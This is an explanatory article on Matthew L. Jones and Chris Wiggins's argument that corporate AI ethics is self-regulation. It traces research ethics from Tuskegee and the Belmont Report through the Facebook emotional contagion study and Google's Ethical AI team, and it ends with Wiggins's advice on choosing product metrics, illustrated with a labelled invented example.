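# Matthew L. Jones and Chris Wiggins on AI ethics and corporate self-regulation

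## Who are Jones and Wiggins, and why do they begin data ethics with the Belmont Report?

Matthew L. Jones is a historian of science at Princeton University, and Chris Wiggins is an applied mathematician at Columbia University who has also led data science in the news business. Together they have written a history of data and drawn from it an argument about ethics in technology companies. In the United States, the government has defined ethical limits for federally funded research on people, and committees enforce them. Companies that build products from data and artificial intelligence (AI) mostly practise self-regulation, which means they write and apply their own limits and judge whether they have kept to them. Jones and Wiggins use the rules for research to show what corporate self-regulation lacks.

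Jones and Wiggins taught a course together at Columbia for seven years, according to Bordonaro's *Matthew Jones Studies the History of Data, Surveillance, and AI* (2026). The course, "Data: Past, Present, and Future", had no prerequisites and drew both humanists and scientists. It grew into a book, *How Data Happened* (2023), which presents data as a tool for arguing about what is true and, in the publisher's summary, as "a means of rearranging or defending power". Wiggins writes about companies partly from the inside. He spent more than a decade leading data and AI work at The New York Times, and in 2026 CNN hired him to run its machine learning. His new job includes using AI to grow advertising and subscription revenue, according to Columbia University's *Wiggins Takes on New Leadership and Research Roles in AI* (2026).

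One of their cases is Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who devised regression, a technique that almost every social scientist now uses. Galton feared that Britain was producing too few great people to rule its empire, and his statistics served the programme of human breeding that he named eugenics. In *A History of Data from the Age of Reason* (2023), an interview with Justin Hendrix of the online journal Tech Policy Press, Wiggins concludes from Galton's example that expressing a worldview in the latest mathematics does not validate it. Once computers could process records at scale, he adds, data itself became a source of power, first for states and later for companies.

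The book's chapter on ethics opens with two quotations. In one, a lawyer complains of wanting to strangle the word "ethics" whenever technology companies use it. The other comes from the Belmont Report, a short American document on research with human subjects. Wiggins places them at opposite ends of a range, from anybody calling anything ethics to a government writing a specification for it. He then asks why a government would write one, and the answer starts with the Tuskegee syphilis study in Alabama.

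### Tuskegee

In 1932 the US Public Health Service, working with the Tuskegee Institute, began to study the course of untreated syphilis. The study initially involved 600 Black men, 399 with syphilis and 201 without, according to the CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*. Researchers did not obtain informed consent. They told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", a local name for several ailments, and gave them free medical exams, meals and burial insurance. By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice for syphilis and was becoming widely available, but the researchers did not offer it. They also kept the men from getting treatment elsewhere. During the Second World War, they secured draft deferments for the men because the armed forces would have treated them, according to the sociologist Matthew Salganik in the *Historical appendix* to *Bit by Bit*.

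The study lasted forty years even though 15 reports on it appeared in the medical literature, so secrecy cannot explain why it went on so long. In the mid-1960s Peter Buxtun, an employee of the Public Health Service, began pressing the service to stop, and in 1969 it convened a panel to review the study's ethics. The panel, all white and mostly doctors, recommended continuing the study. Its members wanted some form of consent, but they judged the men too old and too poorly educated to give it and proposed asking local medical officials instead. The episode bears directly on self-regulation because an organisation explicitly asked a formal panel whether its own conduct was ethical, and the panel cleared it.

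Buxtun then went to the press. In 1972 the journalist Jean Heller broke the story for the Associated Press, and a new advisory panel found the study "ethically unjustified" and its results meagre compared with the known risks. In November 1972 the government announced the end of the study. Wiggins calls the experiment deeply racist and scientifically useless, and he stresses that taxpayers paid for it. Public funding shaped the remedy because Congress could attach conditions to research it already funded.

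### The Act, the commission and the boards

The *National Research Act*, which became law on July 12, 1974, created a national commission of eleven members. Exactly five had to have done research on human subjects, so researchers were a minority. The commission's first task was to identify the basic ethical principles that should underlie such research. Congress also directed the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare to require any organization applying for a grant or contract under the Public Health Service Act to do research on people to give an assurance that it had set up an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews such research to protect the subjects' rights. The secretary had to publish each of the commission's recommendations within 60 days, and then had 180 days to accept it or publish his reasons for refusing.

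The commissioners met monthly for nearly four years. Their statement of principles takes its name from the Smithsonian Institution's Belmont Conference Center, where they held an intensive four-day session in February 1976. Wiggins dates the statement to 1974 in his column *Ethics, Data, and Product* (2017) and to 1978 in the interview with Hendrix. The later date is right, because the chairman, Kenneth Ryan, sent *The Belmont Report* (1978) to the president and Congress with letters dated September 30, 1978. The Act dates from 1974. Some writers give 1979 because the official online text, the HHS's *Read the Belmont Report*, is dated April 18, 1979.

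The boards existed before the government settled the principles they were to apply. The commission examined them in a companion study, which the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published in *Protection of Human Subjects* (1978). It found that most of the 500 institutions with boards had set them up many years before 1974. The department had also issued basic regulations six weeks before the Act. The boards became a legal requirement in 1974, and the agreed statement of their purpose came four years later.

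In the same study, the commissioners explained why they wanted review boards. They wrote that investigators should not be the only judges of whether their research is ethical, because they are "always in positions of potential conflict" between the pursuit of knowledge and the welfare of their subjects. People independent of the research had to share the decision. The commissioners preferred local committees inside each institution to regional or national ones, reasoning that local members know the actual conditions of the work. A review board therefore sits inside the university but operates under federal regulations.

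### Three principles and three procedures

The first Belmont principle is respect for persons. Researchers must treat people as capable of making their own decisions, and must protect those whose capacity to do so is limited, such as young children. Researchers apply this principle through informed consent, which the commissioners divided into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Researchers disclose the study's purpose, its risks and the right to withdraw. They check that people have understood, and they may not win agreement through threats or excessive rewards. The commissioners thought medical custom was an inadequate guide to how much to disclose. They suggested the standard of a "reasonable volunteer", someone who knows that the procedure is not necessary for their own care and must decide whether to take part anyway. Researchers may withhold part of the truth only if the study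 requires it, the undisclosed risks are minimal, and they have an adequate plan to debrief people afterwards where appropriate.

The Belmont Report treats its second principle, beneficence, as an obligation that goes beyond ordinary kindness. It has two rules: do no harm, and maximise possible benefits while minimising possible harms. Researchers meet this obligation by assessing risks and benefits systematically. They separate how likely a harm is from how severe it would be, count psychological, legal, social and economic harms as well as physical ones, and ask whether the study needs human subjects at all. The commissioners expected that researchers could rarely settle the matter with numbers, but they still wanted the reasoning set out in full so that a board could check an investigator's estimates against known facts.

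Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives its benefits, and it is applied through the fair selection of subjects. A board has to ask whether researchers chose a group for reasons connected with the problem under study, or because its members were easy to reach and manipulate. The commissioners' own example was Tuskegee, where researchers used poor rural Black men to study a disease "by no means confined to that population". They also saw that even if every researcher treats every subject fairly, the overall pattern of who gets studied can still be unjust because it follows the inequalities of the surrounding society. Wiggins finds this framework useful for technology, where discussion often narrows to whether an algorithm is fair. Fairness is one part of one principle, so a fair system can still wrong people in other ways, for instance by using their data without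 their consent.

The principles can conflict, as Jones explains to Hendrix with an example. Someone who says that we should not be "Luddites about AI" and must think about its long-term consequences for everybody is reasoning about what is "the best for society taken as a mass". Another person starts from the respect owed to each individual. Jones reads Belmont as requiring careful thought about both.

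The commissioners went somewhat further than that. In the HHS text, they allow that benefits to others may sometimes be enough to justify a risk to the subject, but only "so long as the subjects' rights have been protected", and they rule out brutal or inhumane treatment altogether. Beyond putting a person's rights ahead of gains for society, they did not rank the principles. They admitted that the principles cannot always resolve a particular dispute, so the board still has to decide the case.

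### From principles to rules

Wiggins borrows from legal theory the distinction between principles, standards and rules. Principles state general values, standards turn those values into tests that still call for judgement, and rules are instructions specific enough to check. For consent, respect for persons is the principle, and telling people what a reasonable volunteer would need to know is a standard. The rules are in the Common Rule, the federal regulations that review boards enforce, which list eight elements that a consent document must contain and six optional ones. Each step from principle to rule, Wiggins writes, requires "subjective design choices", so two honest people could start from the same principle and write different rules.

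Salganik reports in *Bit by Bit* that almost all researchers respect the broad goals of Belmont, but that annoyance with the Common Rule and the review boards is widespread. Some critics think the system strikes the wrong balance, or that other methods would serve its goals better. Jones calls the process "arduous and annoying, to many people", and he tells Hendrix that he and Wiggins do not necessarily consider it the right approach. He is interested in how the commissioners' careful thinking about ethics was combined with a bureaucracy that gave it influence over what scientists actually do.

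### Where the boards' reach ends

That hold depends largely on federal money. The 1974 requirement applied to bodies seeking federal grants and contracts, and the current statute, govinfo's *Institutional review boards; ethics guidance program*, works the same way. Many universities apply the Common Rule to all their research, whoever funds it, but it does not automatically apply to a company that takes no federal research money. Drug makers must submit to ethical review even without such money, because a federal agency regulates their products, so private ownership does not in itself exempt a company. The law applies when a company needs something from the government, whether a grant or permission to sell.

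People noticed the gap early. Congress had told the commission to study research that lay outside the secretary's authority, and according to a 1978 notice from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, the commissioners asked for a wider law. It would have set one group of regulations for all human research that the federal government funds, conducts or regulates, and for all human research at institutions that receive federal health money. Even that law would not have covered a social network with no grants and no regulated product. A later bill, the *Human Research Subject Protections Act of 2000*, aimed to cover every human subject regardless of setting or funding source, but the link to funding remains.

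Money is only half of the explanation, because the commissioners also distinguished research from practice. They defined research as testing a hypothesis to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", and practice as work aimed solely at the well-being of an individual patient or client, which needs no review. An A/B test, in which a company shows two versions of a page to different users and keeps the one that performs better, fits neither definition well. The company wants to learn about its own product, which is hardly general knowledge, and it is usually pursuing its own results more than the good of any one user. The commissioners did say that any element of research in an activity should trigger review, but a company can answer that it is improving a service, not doing research.

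Hand (2018), in *Aspects of Data Ethics in a Changing World*, observes that live data collection increasingly intertwines the two kinds of work, citing Facebook's controversial emotional contagion study. He also points to a gap in the Common Rule of 1991, which exempted research on existing data if the data were publicly available or if the investigator recorded them without identifying anyone. Analysts have since re-identified people by linking anonymised public datasets, which undermines the assumption behind the exemption. The commissioners had not claimed to cover everything, and in a footnote they declined to set any policy on "social experimentation", leaving it to a successor body.

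### The Menlo Report

Computer scientists also tried to extend Belmont. In the 1990s and 2000s, security researchers had run ethically doubtful studies, taking over networks of hijacked computers or breaking into thousands of machines with weak passwords. Starting in 2009, a group of computer scientists, lawyers and officials, backed by the Department of Homeland Security, developed guidelines for computing research, which they released in 2012 as the Menlo Report. The group kept the three Belmont principles and added a fourth, respect for law and public interest. They also asked researchers to consider everyone a study might affect, not only direct participants, and to ask "could this harm people?" instead of "does this involve human subjects?"

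Encore, a project that measured internet censorship through the browsers of people visiting ordinary websites, shows why the wording matters. Review boards at Princeton and Georgia Tech ruled that it did not involve human subjects and needed no review. Yet Salganik points out that, in an extreme case, a repressive government might have jailed innocent people because of it.

Katie Shilton and Megan Finn later interviewed participants in the Menlo effort. Shilton says in TRAILS's *Navigating Controversy in Computing Research* that the authors were gloomy at first and feared the report had not had the impact they wanted. They were more hopeful when Shilton and Finn went back to check quotations before publication. Conferences on network measurement and computer security were increasingly requiring ethics statements in papers and citing Menlo as they did so. Shilton calls this the first sign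 of "teeth", since a researcher who leaves out the statement might not get published. She credits the change partly to the authors' standing in the field, because they sat on the committees that ran the conferences. She also concedes that most computing researchers have never heard of the report. Conferences also have leverage only over people who want to publish, which excludes companies that keep their experiments private.

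The Belmont vocabulary reached technology companies mainly through the people they hired. Wiggins tells Hendrix that former academics often run these companies, that others move back and forth through a "revolving door", and that the social scientists among them learned to think about ethics in the Belmont tradition, which he describes as "partially, but not perfectly, grafted" onto the way people talk about corporate uses of data. A researcher who leaves a university for a platform still knows what informed consent means, but she no longer answers to a review board required by federal law, and her new employer usually has no research grant to lose. Wiggins said in 2017 that the review boards have "no teeth when it comes to private enterprise".

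## Why do they say ethics statements leave companies governing themselves?

When Wiggins says that review boards have no teeth in private enterprise, he is taking one step in a longer argument about corporate ethics. He and Jones never set it out formally, but across their interviews and Wiggins's columns it runs roughly like this:

1. "Ethics" is a loose word, and people can stretch it to cover very different conduct.
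2. When a word is that loose, whoever holds power over an activity gets to decide what it means there.
3. In a technology company the managers hold that power, because the review boards that settle the matter for university research have no force over private firms.
4. So a company's ethical principles bind it only for as long as the company wants them to.

Wiggins told Hendrix that the word "ethics" is "malleable", and that when powerful people define it, their definition often falls short of what someone worried about consumer protection means by it. Even an executive who writes principles sincerely can still be the person who interprets them, judges whether the company has kept them and rewrites them when they get in the way.

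Ethics washing is a more serious charge. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious*, define it as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting in ways that sufficiently match the signal. Some writers define it by motive, such as a wish to head off regulation, but Biddle and his co-authors prefer behaviour because outsiders can observe it. By their definition, a company that keeps all its promises is not ethics washing, but it is still governing itself, so Jones and Wiggins's argument still applies.

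Wiggins still thinks there are limits on what companies can do. In 2017 he listed five groups whose decisions constrain them: governments, investors, paying customers, the users who supply data, and the data scientists who turn that data into revenue. Any of the last four can leave a company. He imagined data scientists leaving advertising platforms much as developers left finance after the crash of 2008. He claims that the limits come from these groups, and that a statement of principles adds little unless one of them is prepared to act on it.

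### Substance and an institution

Jones told Hendrix that ethics needs two things to work. The first is what he calls "thickness", a developed account of what is owed to people, including what to do when duties conflict. The second is a place in an institution that gives it "purchase" on what people do. The Belmont system had both, but Jones says neither is particularly clear in companies.

If a company's principles are just a list of words such as "fairness" and "accountability", even a powerful committee can interpret them to mean almost anything. A careful code also needs someone with the authority to enforce it. Otherwise, the company will probably set it aside the first time it conflicts with a product launch.

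Jones has good reason to be cautious about taking review boards as the model. Metcalf and Crawford point out in *Where are human subjects in Big Data research* (2016) that the boards are a form of self-regulation, because federal rules give research institutions the power and the responsibility to police their own researchers. This weakens the contrast between universities under outside control and companies without it, although a university still cannot remove a federal requirement it finds inconvenient.

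An institution with the power to stop a bad study can also obstruct a very good one if it enforces a poor rule. Metcalf and Crawford describe a study of infections in intensive care, in which hospitals required doctors to follow a simple checklist of accepted practices when inserting catheters. The checklist saved 1,500 lives and $200 million in 18 months. But the research team faced penalties because federal agencies classed the work as research and the team had not obtained informed consent from every patient and practitioner. This risk is presumably why Jones asks for careful ethical thinking as well as enforcement.

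### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what nearly 700,000 people saw in their news feeds. An algorithm already chose which of their friends' posts to show. The researchers made it leave out a share of the posts containing positive words for some users, and a share of those containing negative words for others. They then counted the positive and negative words in these users' own posts. Users who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and the opposite happened to users who saw fewer negative posts.

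The effect was tiny: Adam Kramer, the Facebook data scientist who led the study, put it at about one fewer emotional word per thousand over the following week. This suggests the study did little harm, although a small average can hide larger effects on a few vulnerable people. The size of the effect doesn't resolve the problem of consent, because Facebook had not told the users about the experiment. When Kramer and two co-authors published the results in 2014, they treated acceptance of the site's data policy as informed consent. Someone who had clicked through that policy years earlier had no way to know about the study or withdraw from it.

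Public anger followed, and people asked who had approved the experiment. One co-author, Jeff Hancock, was then at Cornell University. Cornell's review board cleared his part because Facebook had already collected the data when he joined, so his analysis did not count as intervening in anyone's life. Metcalf and Crawford found no sign that Facebook had put the experiment itself through independent review, which it had no obligation to do as a private company.

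The best defence of Facebook comes from the legal scholar Michelle Meyer, whose argument Metcalf and Crawford report. She describes an "A/B illusion", in which people scrutinise the change an experiment introduces and forget to do the same for what was there before. Facebook's ordinary feed also affected its users' moods, and no one had shown that it was better for them than the altered one. If a company may change its feed for everybody without asking, it seems odd to object when it changes the feed for some people and measures what happens.

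Meyer is right that the ordinary feed deserves the same scrutiny, but this makes the problem for self-regulation larger, because the company also makes decisions about the ordinary feed on its own. Metcalf and Crawford accept that the old distinction between research and practice suits data science poorly. They conclude that the field needs its own transparent and enforceable norms, while Meyer worries that poorly suited research rules would burden useful testing.

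Facebook responded by building an internal review process, which two of its employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, described in *Evolving the IRB* (2016). A research manager first reviews each proposal and can refer sensitive ones to a group of employees with expertise in areas such as law, ethics and policy. The group weighs the benefits of the research against possible harm, considers whether it fits users' expectations, and checks how the researchers will protect people's information.

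Facebook's review process was a real improvement on 2012. Its questions resemble those a university board would ask, and by Jones's standard it has some substance. Its institutional basis is much weaker, because Facebook wrote the criteria, employs the reviewers and can abolish the process. People outside the company also cannot tell how often the reviewers refuse a study, which is probably the most useful thing to know about any such group.

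### Google's Ethical AI team

Unlike a review group, which can at least say no, Google's Ethical AI team mostly had to rely on persuasion. Margaret Mitchell formed the team in late 2017 to study the social effects of the company's technology, and Timnit Gebru joined as co-leader in September 2018. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that it grew to about a dozen people.

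The team had real influence on Google's products. After a team member pointed out that Gmail's suggested replies defaulted to "he" when a message mentioned an engineer, Google removed gendered pronouns from the feature. The cloud division adopted the team's "model cards", which describe where an algorithm performs well and where it fails. With the team's help, Google also gave up potential revenue by limiting a face-recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs for almost any use.

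The break came over a paper about large language models, the software that now runs chatbots. Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors surveyed known problems with these systems, including their energy use and the biases in training data too large for anyone to check. The paper reported no new experiments, and it had passed Google's internal review before they submitted it to a conference. In November 2020 a Google executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. Gebru's manager received a list of objections with instructions to read it to her but not send it.

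Gebru offered to remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more transparent process for future work. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave after a transition. She also sent an internal mailing list a message accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment at once. Google maintains that Gebru resigned, while Gebru says it fired her. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell too, saying she had broken its code of conduct and taken confidential documents. Mitchell's lawyers said she had lost her job after raising concerns about race and gender equity.

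Simonite does not establish who decided to stop the paper, or why. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, said the paper fell below the company's standard, partly because one section left out newer work on reducing energy use. Outside researchers doubted this was reason enough to withdraw it, since authors normally just add missing citations, and the conference accepted the paper. One Google employee said research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising. Some colleagues thought Gebru's conduct was unusually confrontational, and others suspected a turf war between teams.

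The argument about self-regulation holds whichever of these accounts is correct, because in each one Google's managers decided what counted as acceptable criticism of a technology Google was selling. They could reopen a review the paper had already passed, without telling the authors who the new reviewers were. Google later announced that research on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams, which gave people with a stake in the products more say. Mitchell had told executives that publishing the paper would strengthen the case that Google could police itself. Deborah Raji, a researcher who had collaborated with Gebru, concluded that "true accountability needs to come from the outside".

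Google said at the time that it still had hundreds of people working on responsible AI and would expand those teams. Two years later, in Future Hindsight's *People Power and AI* (2023), Wiggins spoke of "the decimation of all of the AI ethics teams" at the major technology companies, and said some firms were simply giving up on the attempt. "All" is too strong. Google's statement deserves some weight, and Microsoft cut its ethics and society team in early 2023 but kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. But Wiggins was right about how easily companies could cut these teams, since no law required the teams to exist.

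### Google rewrites its principles

Google's treatment of its published AI principles is a clearer test, because the wording is public and no one disputes that it changed. In 2018 thousands of employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google said it would not renew the contract, then published principles promising not to design or deploy AI for weapons meant to hurt people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

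On February 4, 2025, Google removed both promises. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that when the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to a company blog post that did not mention the promises. In the post, Google cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. Senator Edward Markey complained in a letter on his Senate website that the closest the post came to acknowledging the change was a vague promise to pursue AI responsibly. Google (2026) confirms in its latest responsibility report that it updated the principles in 2025 and says they still guide its work.

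Google's old AI principles ruled out technologies whose purpose contravened "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) points out. The new text, quoted in Quartz, repeats that phrase, but Google now promises oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms "to align with" user goals, social responsibility and those principles. In Wiggins's terms, Google replaced a rule with a standard. It is much harder for an outsider to check whether the company's due diligence is appropriate than whether it is building a weapon.

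Google's decision to drop its pledge is the strongest evidence for the claim that principles bind a company only while it wants them to. Google could withdraw the promise without breaking it or asking anyone's permission. But the pledge stood for more than six years, and it began with a staff revolt, so employees did constrain the company for a time. The change also doesn't show that Google was behaving worse in 2025. Someone who believes that democracies need the best available weapons could defend the new policy on moral grounds, and Google's post leaned toward that argument. Both policies can pass as ethical, as one would expect if the word is as loose as Wiggins thinks.

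Companies sometimes keep limits that cost them a great deal, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon over the uses of its model Claude. Jones and Wiggins can accept such cases, because their point is that the public has to rely on the company to keep making that choice.

### Does misuse discredit ethics?

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, argues against taking this criticism as a reason to give up on ethics and talk only about law and power. She says companies have used the language of ethics to support deregulation and self-regulation, and critics have responded by treating moral philosophy as if it were the same thing as an ethics board or a public relations campaign. She thinks these critics are also wrong to assume that people must choose between philosophy and political organising, and to dismiss philosophy as ivory-tower talk. For Bietti, ethics is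 a way of inquiring into any arrangement, including self-regulation. A critic would use ethical reasoning to explain what was wrong with the Facebook study.

Harcourt (2026) argues in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* that criticism of AI can help the rest of us obscure our responsibility for the values and behaviour these systems embody. That is a fair point, but it fits the cases here poorly, because Facebook's users did not choose the experiment and the public had no say in what happened to Gebru's paper.

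Jones and Wiggins agree with most of Bietti's case. Wiggins finds the lawyer's complaint about the word "ethics" reasonable, but he treats Belmont as ethics done seriously. Jones's demand for substance as well as enforcement would make no sense if he thought moral reasoning was a sham. Wiggins ends his 2017 column by saying that it is up to people collectively to make ethics guide and constrain companies. Their emphasis differs somewhat from Bietti's, since Bietti values ethics as inquiry even when it constrains nobody, whereas Jones and Wiggins are mainly interested in how it comes to limit what people do.

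A harder objection is that some corporate ethics offices may be serious, and that a general argument about self-regulation does not distinguish them from the rest. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade say that an office has power if it handles uncertainties that matter to the organisation, if the company could not easily replace it, and if closing it would quickly disrupt the company's main work. They consider an office that fails this test merely symbolic.

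Google announced an external advisory council on AI in March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later, after critics inside and outside the company objected to its membership. The members were to be unpaid volunteers who met four times a year and gave advice that the company could ignore.

The Ethical AI team is a harder case. It probably fails too, since Google removed both its leaders and announced a few months later that large language models would play a bigger part in search. Yet the team had changed products that many people used. Biddle and colleagues concede that an office without power might do some good, but they still call it performative. That seems too harsh here, because the team had influence until its work conflicted with something the company cared about more.

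Their practical questions are more useful than the label "ethics washing". Outsiders can ask whether an ethics office may refuse a project and whether it ever has, who can dismiss its members, and whether employees are free to criticise the company. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone but the companies. Biddle and colleagues argue that a company that advertises its ethics takes on a duty to answer such questions, and they count a refusal to answer as evidence, though not proof, of ethics washing.

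They also ask when an ethics office would have power. They suggest three sources, most of which appear in Wiggins's 2017 list: pressure from the public or the market, pressure from governments, and demands from people the company needs to keep, such as major investors or staff who are hard to replace. An ethics office inside a company can be serious, but its power depends on whether someone can impose consequences on the company for ignoring it.

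## What do they advise people who build data products to do?

Jones and Wiggins's history contains little practical instruction. In SuperDataScience's *SDS 703* (2023), Wiggins says they tried not to prescribe how to do ethics in it. The advice comes mostly from Wiggins's own columns and talks from 2017 to 2019, and from *Data Science in Context*, a 2022 textbook he wrote with three computer scientists. One of them, Alfred Spector, says in MIT EECS's *Big data, bigger ideas* that Wiggins was the major contributor to the textbook's sections on Belmont and applied ethics.

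Wiggins separates defining ethics from designing for ethics. A company defines ethics by choosing its principles, and designs for ethics by building a process that applies them to its decisions. Thomas and Wiggins (2019), in *A Conversation about Tech Ethics*, warn that discussions quickly get muddled when people switch between the two. A team might argue about whether a feature respects its users when its members actually disagree about who has the authority to delay the launch.

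### Principles for a product

Principles have to be specific enough to mean something, and Wiggins thinks "don't be evil" is too vague. But if they are too specific, they become rules that change with every new context. He compares principles to the US Bill of Rights, which Americans have spent centuries working out in practice.

In a 2018 column for the Columbia Data Science Institute, Wiggins proposes five principles for products. Three come from the Belmont Report, and the fourth, respect for law and public interest, comes from the Menlo Report. The fifth is security, which includes both information security and "cognitive security", roughly protecting people from manipulation. He thinks security is particularly hard for open platforms because they become easier to exploit as they grow more complex.

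Wiggins adapted Belmont further in a 2019 talk at Berkeley, which Spencer (2019) wrote up in *Data Ethics* with Wiggins's feedback. He calls informed consent "a murky concept" when private companies offer free services in exchange for data, so he would also ask whether users can make autonomous decisions about how a company uses their data. He wants companies to weigh benefits as well as harms, since a company could avoid harming people by never dealing with them. Belmont already included both, so this mainly corrects the shorthand "do no harm" in his 2018 list.

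For justice, he proposes asking whether you would be happy to be any of the participants in the system. In a ride-hailing service, these are the passenger, the driver and the company. In Spencer's version, the question is whether all three are "equally happy", which is a stricter and probably unworkable test, since the passenger wants a low fare and the driver a high one. The first version is more useful because a designer could accept the driver's place without thinking it as good as the passenger's, while someone who would refuse to drive on the company's terms has found a problem.

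Wiggins doesn't want companies to use the principles as a checklist. He thinks checklists work well for problems people have solved many times, but that a new product usually requires balancing conflicting principles. In *A Principlist Approach to Ethical Considerations*, Spector, Norvig and colleagues (2022) likewise argue that principles should be broad enough to capture these tensions. The textbook also contains a seven-part checklist, which Spector counts among its most important contributions. A checklist can remind a team to ask about consent, but the team still has to decide how much profit or convenience to give up for it.

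### How a goal becomes a number

Most people who build a product work with a key performance indicator (KPI), a number their team is supposed to improve, and never directly with the company's principles. Leaders set company goals, such as revenue, and managers translate these into objectives for each team and then into KPIs, such as the time people spend in an app or the probability that they click on something. Machine learning makes the choice of KPI especially important. In a definition Wiggins assigns to his students, the field concerns computer systems that "automatically improve through experience", and someone has to decide what counts as improvement.

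A KPI is only a stand-in for the goal. Wiggins says that all KPIs are "wrong" in this sense, though some are useful. Goodhart's law describes the danger of optimising for one. Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, quotes it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Suppose that people usually watch more when they are enjoying themselves. Watch time is then a rough measure of enjoyment, as long as nobody is trying to raise it. Once a recommendation system searches for anything that increases watch time, it will also find videos that keep people watching for other reasons, such as outrage or an inability to stop. Watch time keeps rising but becomes a worse measure of enjoyment. Thomas considers this a basic problem for AI because most current methods work by optimising metrics.

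YouTube is one of Wiggins's two examples. He quotes Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, who told the Guardian that watch time was the priority and that "everything else was considered a distraction". The blogger glinden (2023) quotes a YouTube executive who justified this by saying that people who spend more of their valuable time on YouTube videos "must perforce be happier with those videos". That inference would be reasonable if people watched only what they were glad to have watched. Wiggins calls watch time the recommendation engine's only KPI, which may be too strong, since YouTube's own researchers wrote that they could also measure click-through rates and many other metrics. But they described these as measures of engagement too, so adding them would not show whether people were better off.

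Wiggins's other example is a 2016 memo by the Facebook executive Andrew Bosworth, later leaked to BuzzFeed. Bosworth wrote that anything that lets Facebook connect more people more often is "de facto good". Wiggins reads him as making the metric an end in itself. On that reading, no evidence about users' lives could show that the company had chosen the wrong metric. The YouTube executive at least treated watch time as evidence of happiness, which one could check. Wiggins tells teams that if they find themselves calling a metric the "de facto" goal, they are doing it wrong.

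### The four steps, with an example

Wiggins's 2018 column ends with a procedure:

1. Define the principles in advance.
2. Before optimising a KPI, consider how it fits or conflicts with the principles, and write that down.
3. Monitor what users experience, with both numbers and conversations.
4. Revise the KPIs in light of what you find, and repeat.

An example with an invented video service and figures shows how this could work. The company wants people to find videos worth their time, and its recommendation team has turned that goal into a KPI, average minutes watched per user per day. The company begins by adopting the five principles. Under respect for persons, it commits to letting people stop watching when they want to.

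Next, the team writes down how the KPI could go wrong. Minutes might rise because the suggestions are better, or because the next video starts before a tired viewer decides to leave. Wiggins wants companies to share this reasoning at least internally. A written record also makes it harder for the team to say later that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

The team then tests two new versions of the system against the current one and interviews some of the people who used them. Several say they stayed up later than they meant to. None of the company's metrics recorded this, so the team adds a survey question asking whether the time was well spent. Wiggins wants engineers to learn from user research mainly because they can't predict everything users will experience, so they can't know what to measure. Trying the product themselves won't solve the problem, because their interests and values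 may differ from their users'.

| Version (invented figures) | Minutes per user per day | Users who say the time was well spent |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 40 | 70% |
| B | 48 | 58% |
| C | 44 | 69% |

If the team only cares about minutes, it will launch version B. Wiggins suggests optimising one KPI while constraining another that comes from user research, such as people's exposure to a diversity of opinion. Here the second measure is the survey result. The team sets a floor of 68% and chooses the version *v* that solves

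maximise *M*(*v*) subject to *S*(*v*) ≥ 68%,

where *M* is minutes watched and *S* is the share of users who say the time was well spent. Version B fails the constraint, so the team chooses version C. The company gives up four minutes per user per day compared with B, which is what its principle costs in this case.

The team could instead combine the two measures in a single score, but then enough extra minutes could make up for any fall in satisfaction, which a floor prevents. If each percentage point were worth a quarter of a minute, B would beat C by 62.5 to 61.25.

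An average can still hide a serious problem in one group. Suppose that teenagers are 10% of the users, and that before the change 70% of both teenagers and adults said their time was well spent. Under version C, the figure is 72% for adults but only 42% for teenagers. The overall figure is still 69%, so version C clears the floor even though it is much worse for teenagers. In the fourth step, the team applies the floor to each group separately and puts teenagers back on the current version.

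The survey result is now a target, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. A team under pressure could raise it by surveying people only after short, pleasant sessions. So the steps have to repeat, and the interviews should continue after the team has a number it likes. Wiggins quotes the statistician John Tukey, who preferred "an approximate answer to the right question" to an exact answer to the wrong one.

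The procedure doesn't specify where the team should set the floor. No principle requires 68% rather than 60% or 75%, and which version people get depends on that choice. Wiggins would presumably call it another subjective design choice. His steps usefully make the choice visible, but the company still makes it.

### Who should be responsible

Wiggins thinks the process has to start with leaders, because they set the goals that determine the KPIs. An engineer can object that watch time is a bad target, but she usually can't replace it. Thomas and Wiggins suggest looking at the seniority of the person who speaks about ethics. They think it should be the chief executive, but at most companies it isn't. They also consider it a warning sign when a company leaves content moderation to contractors, since moderators deal with some of its users' worst experiences.

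Wiggins doesn't recommend one structure for every company. In the SuperDataScience interview, he says that some may want one person in charge, others a group, and others an ethical audit before each launch. He describes decisions to hire, promote or launch as "pause points" at which people can ask whether they are acting on their principles. He argues that data scientists should take part and shouldn't dismiss ethics as another department's job. He adds that a company can keep monitoring software after launch and change it or shut it off, which is much harder to do with a hammer it has already sold. The monitoring needs statistics as well as interviews, because an algorithm may harm only some of its users, in ways no individual would notice.

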